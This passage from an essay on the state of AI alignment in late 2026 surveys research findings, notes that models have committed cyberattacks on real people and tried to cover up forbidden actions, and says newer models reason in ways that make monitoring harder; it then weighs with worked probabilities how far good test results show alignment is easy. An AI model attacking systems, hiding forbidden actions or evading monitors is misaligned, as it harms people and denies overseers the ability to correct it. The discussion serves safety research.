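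Other results are also mixed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were previously trained on different documents about how they should behave. This is useful to developers, but it also means that alignment training alone doesn't determine a model's values. OpenAI reported that rewarding good traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour broadly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the effect on one open model but found it much weaker on others, perhaps because the training data wasn't good enough for the newer models or because those models had less room to improve.

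Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some failures have been serious, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Models are also becoming harder to check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore putting more work into examining models' internal activity.

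Alignment in late 2026 therefore looks fairly tractable for failures that people can measure, but uncertain for the rest. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. But he also told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because models weren't yet really superhuman.

The value of good behaviour as evidence that alignment is easy depends on how often a hard-to-align system would behave just as well. Suppose we start with a 70% probability that alignment is hard, and good test results have a 90% chance of appearing if it is easy. If they have a 60% chance of appearing when alignment is hard, seeing them lowers the probability that it is hard to 61%. If models have become so good at hiding problems that this chance is 85%, the same results lower the probability only to 69%.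 The cautious plan is better in both cases.

A more demanding test could justify the bold plan. Researchers can build a hidden flaw into a model and, because they know what the flaw is, check whether their methods find and remove it. If they had a 90% chance of succeeding when alignment is easy and only a 30% chance when it is hard, success would lower the probability that alignment is hard from 70% to about 44%. The bold plan would then be ahead by a little over one point.
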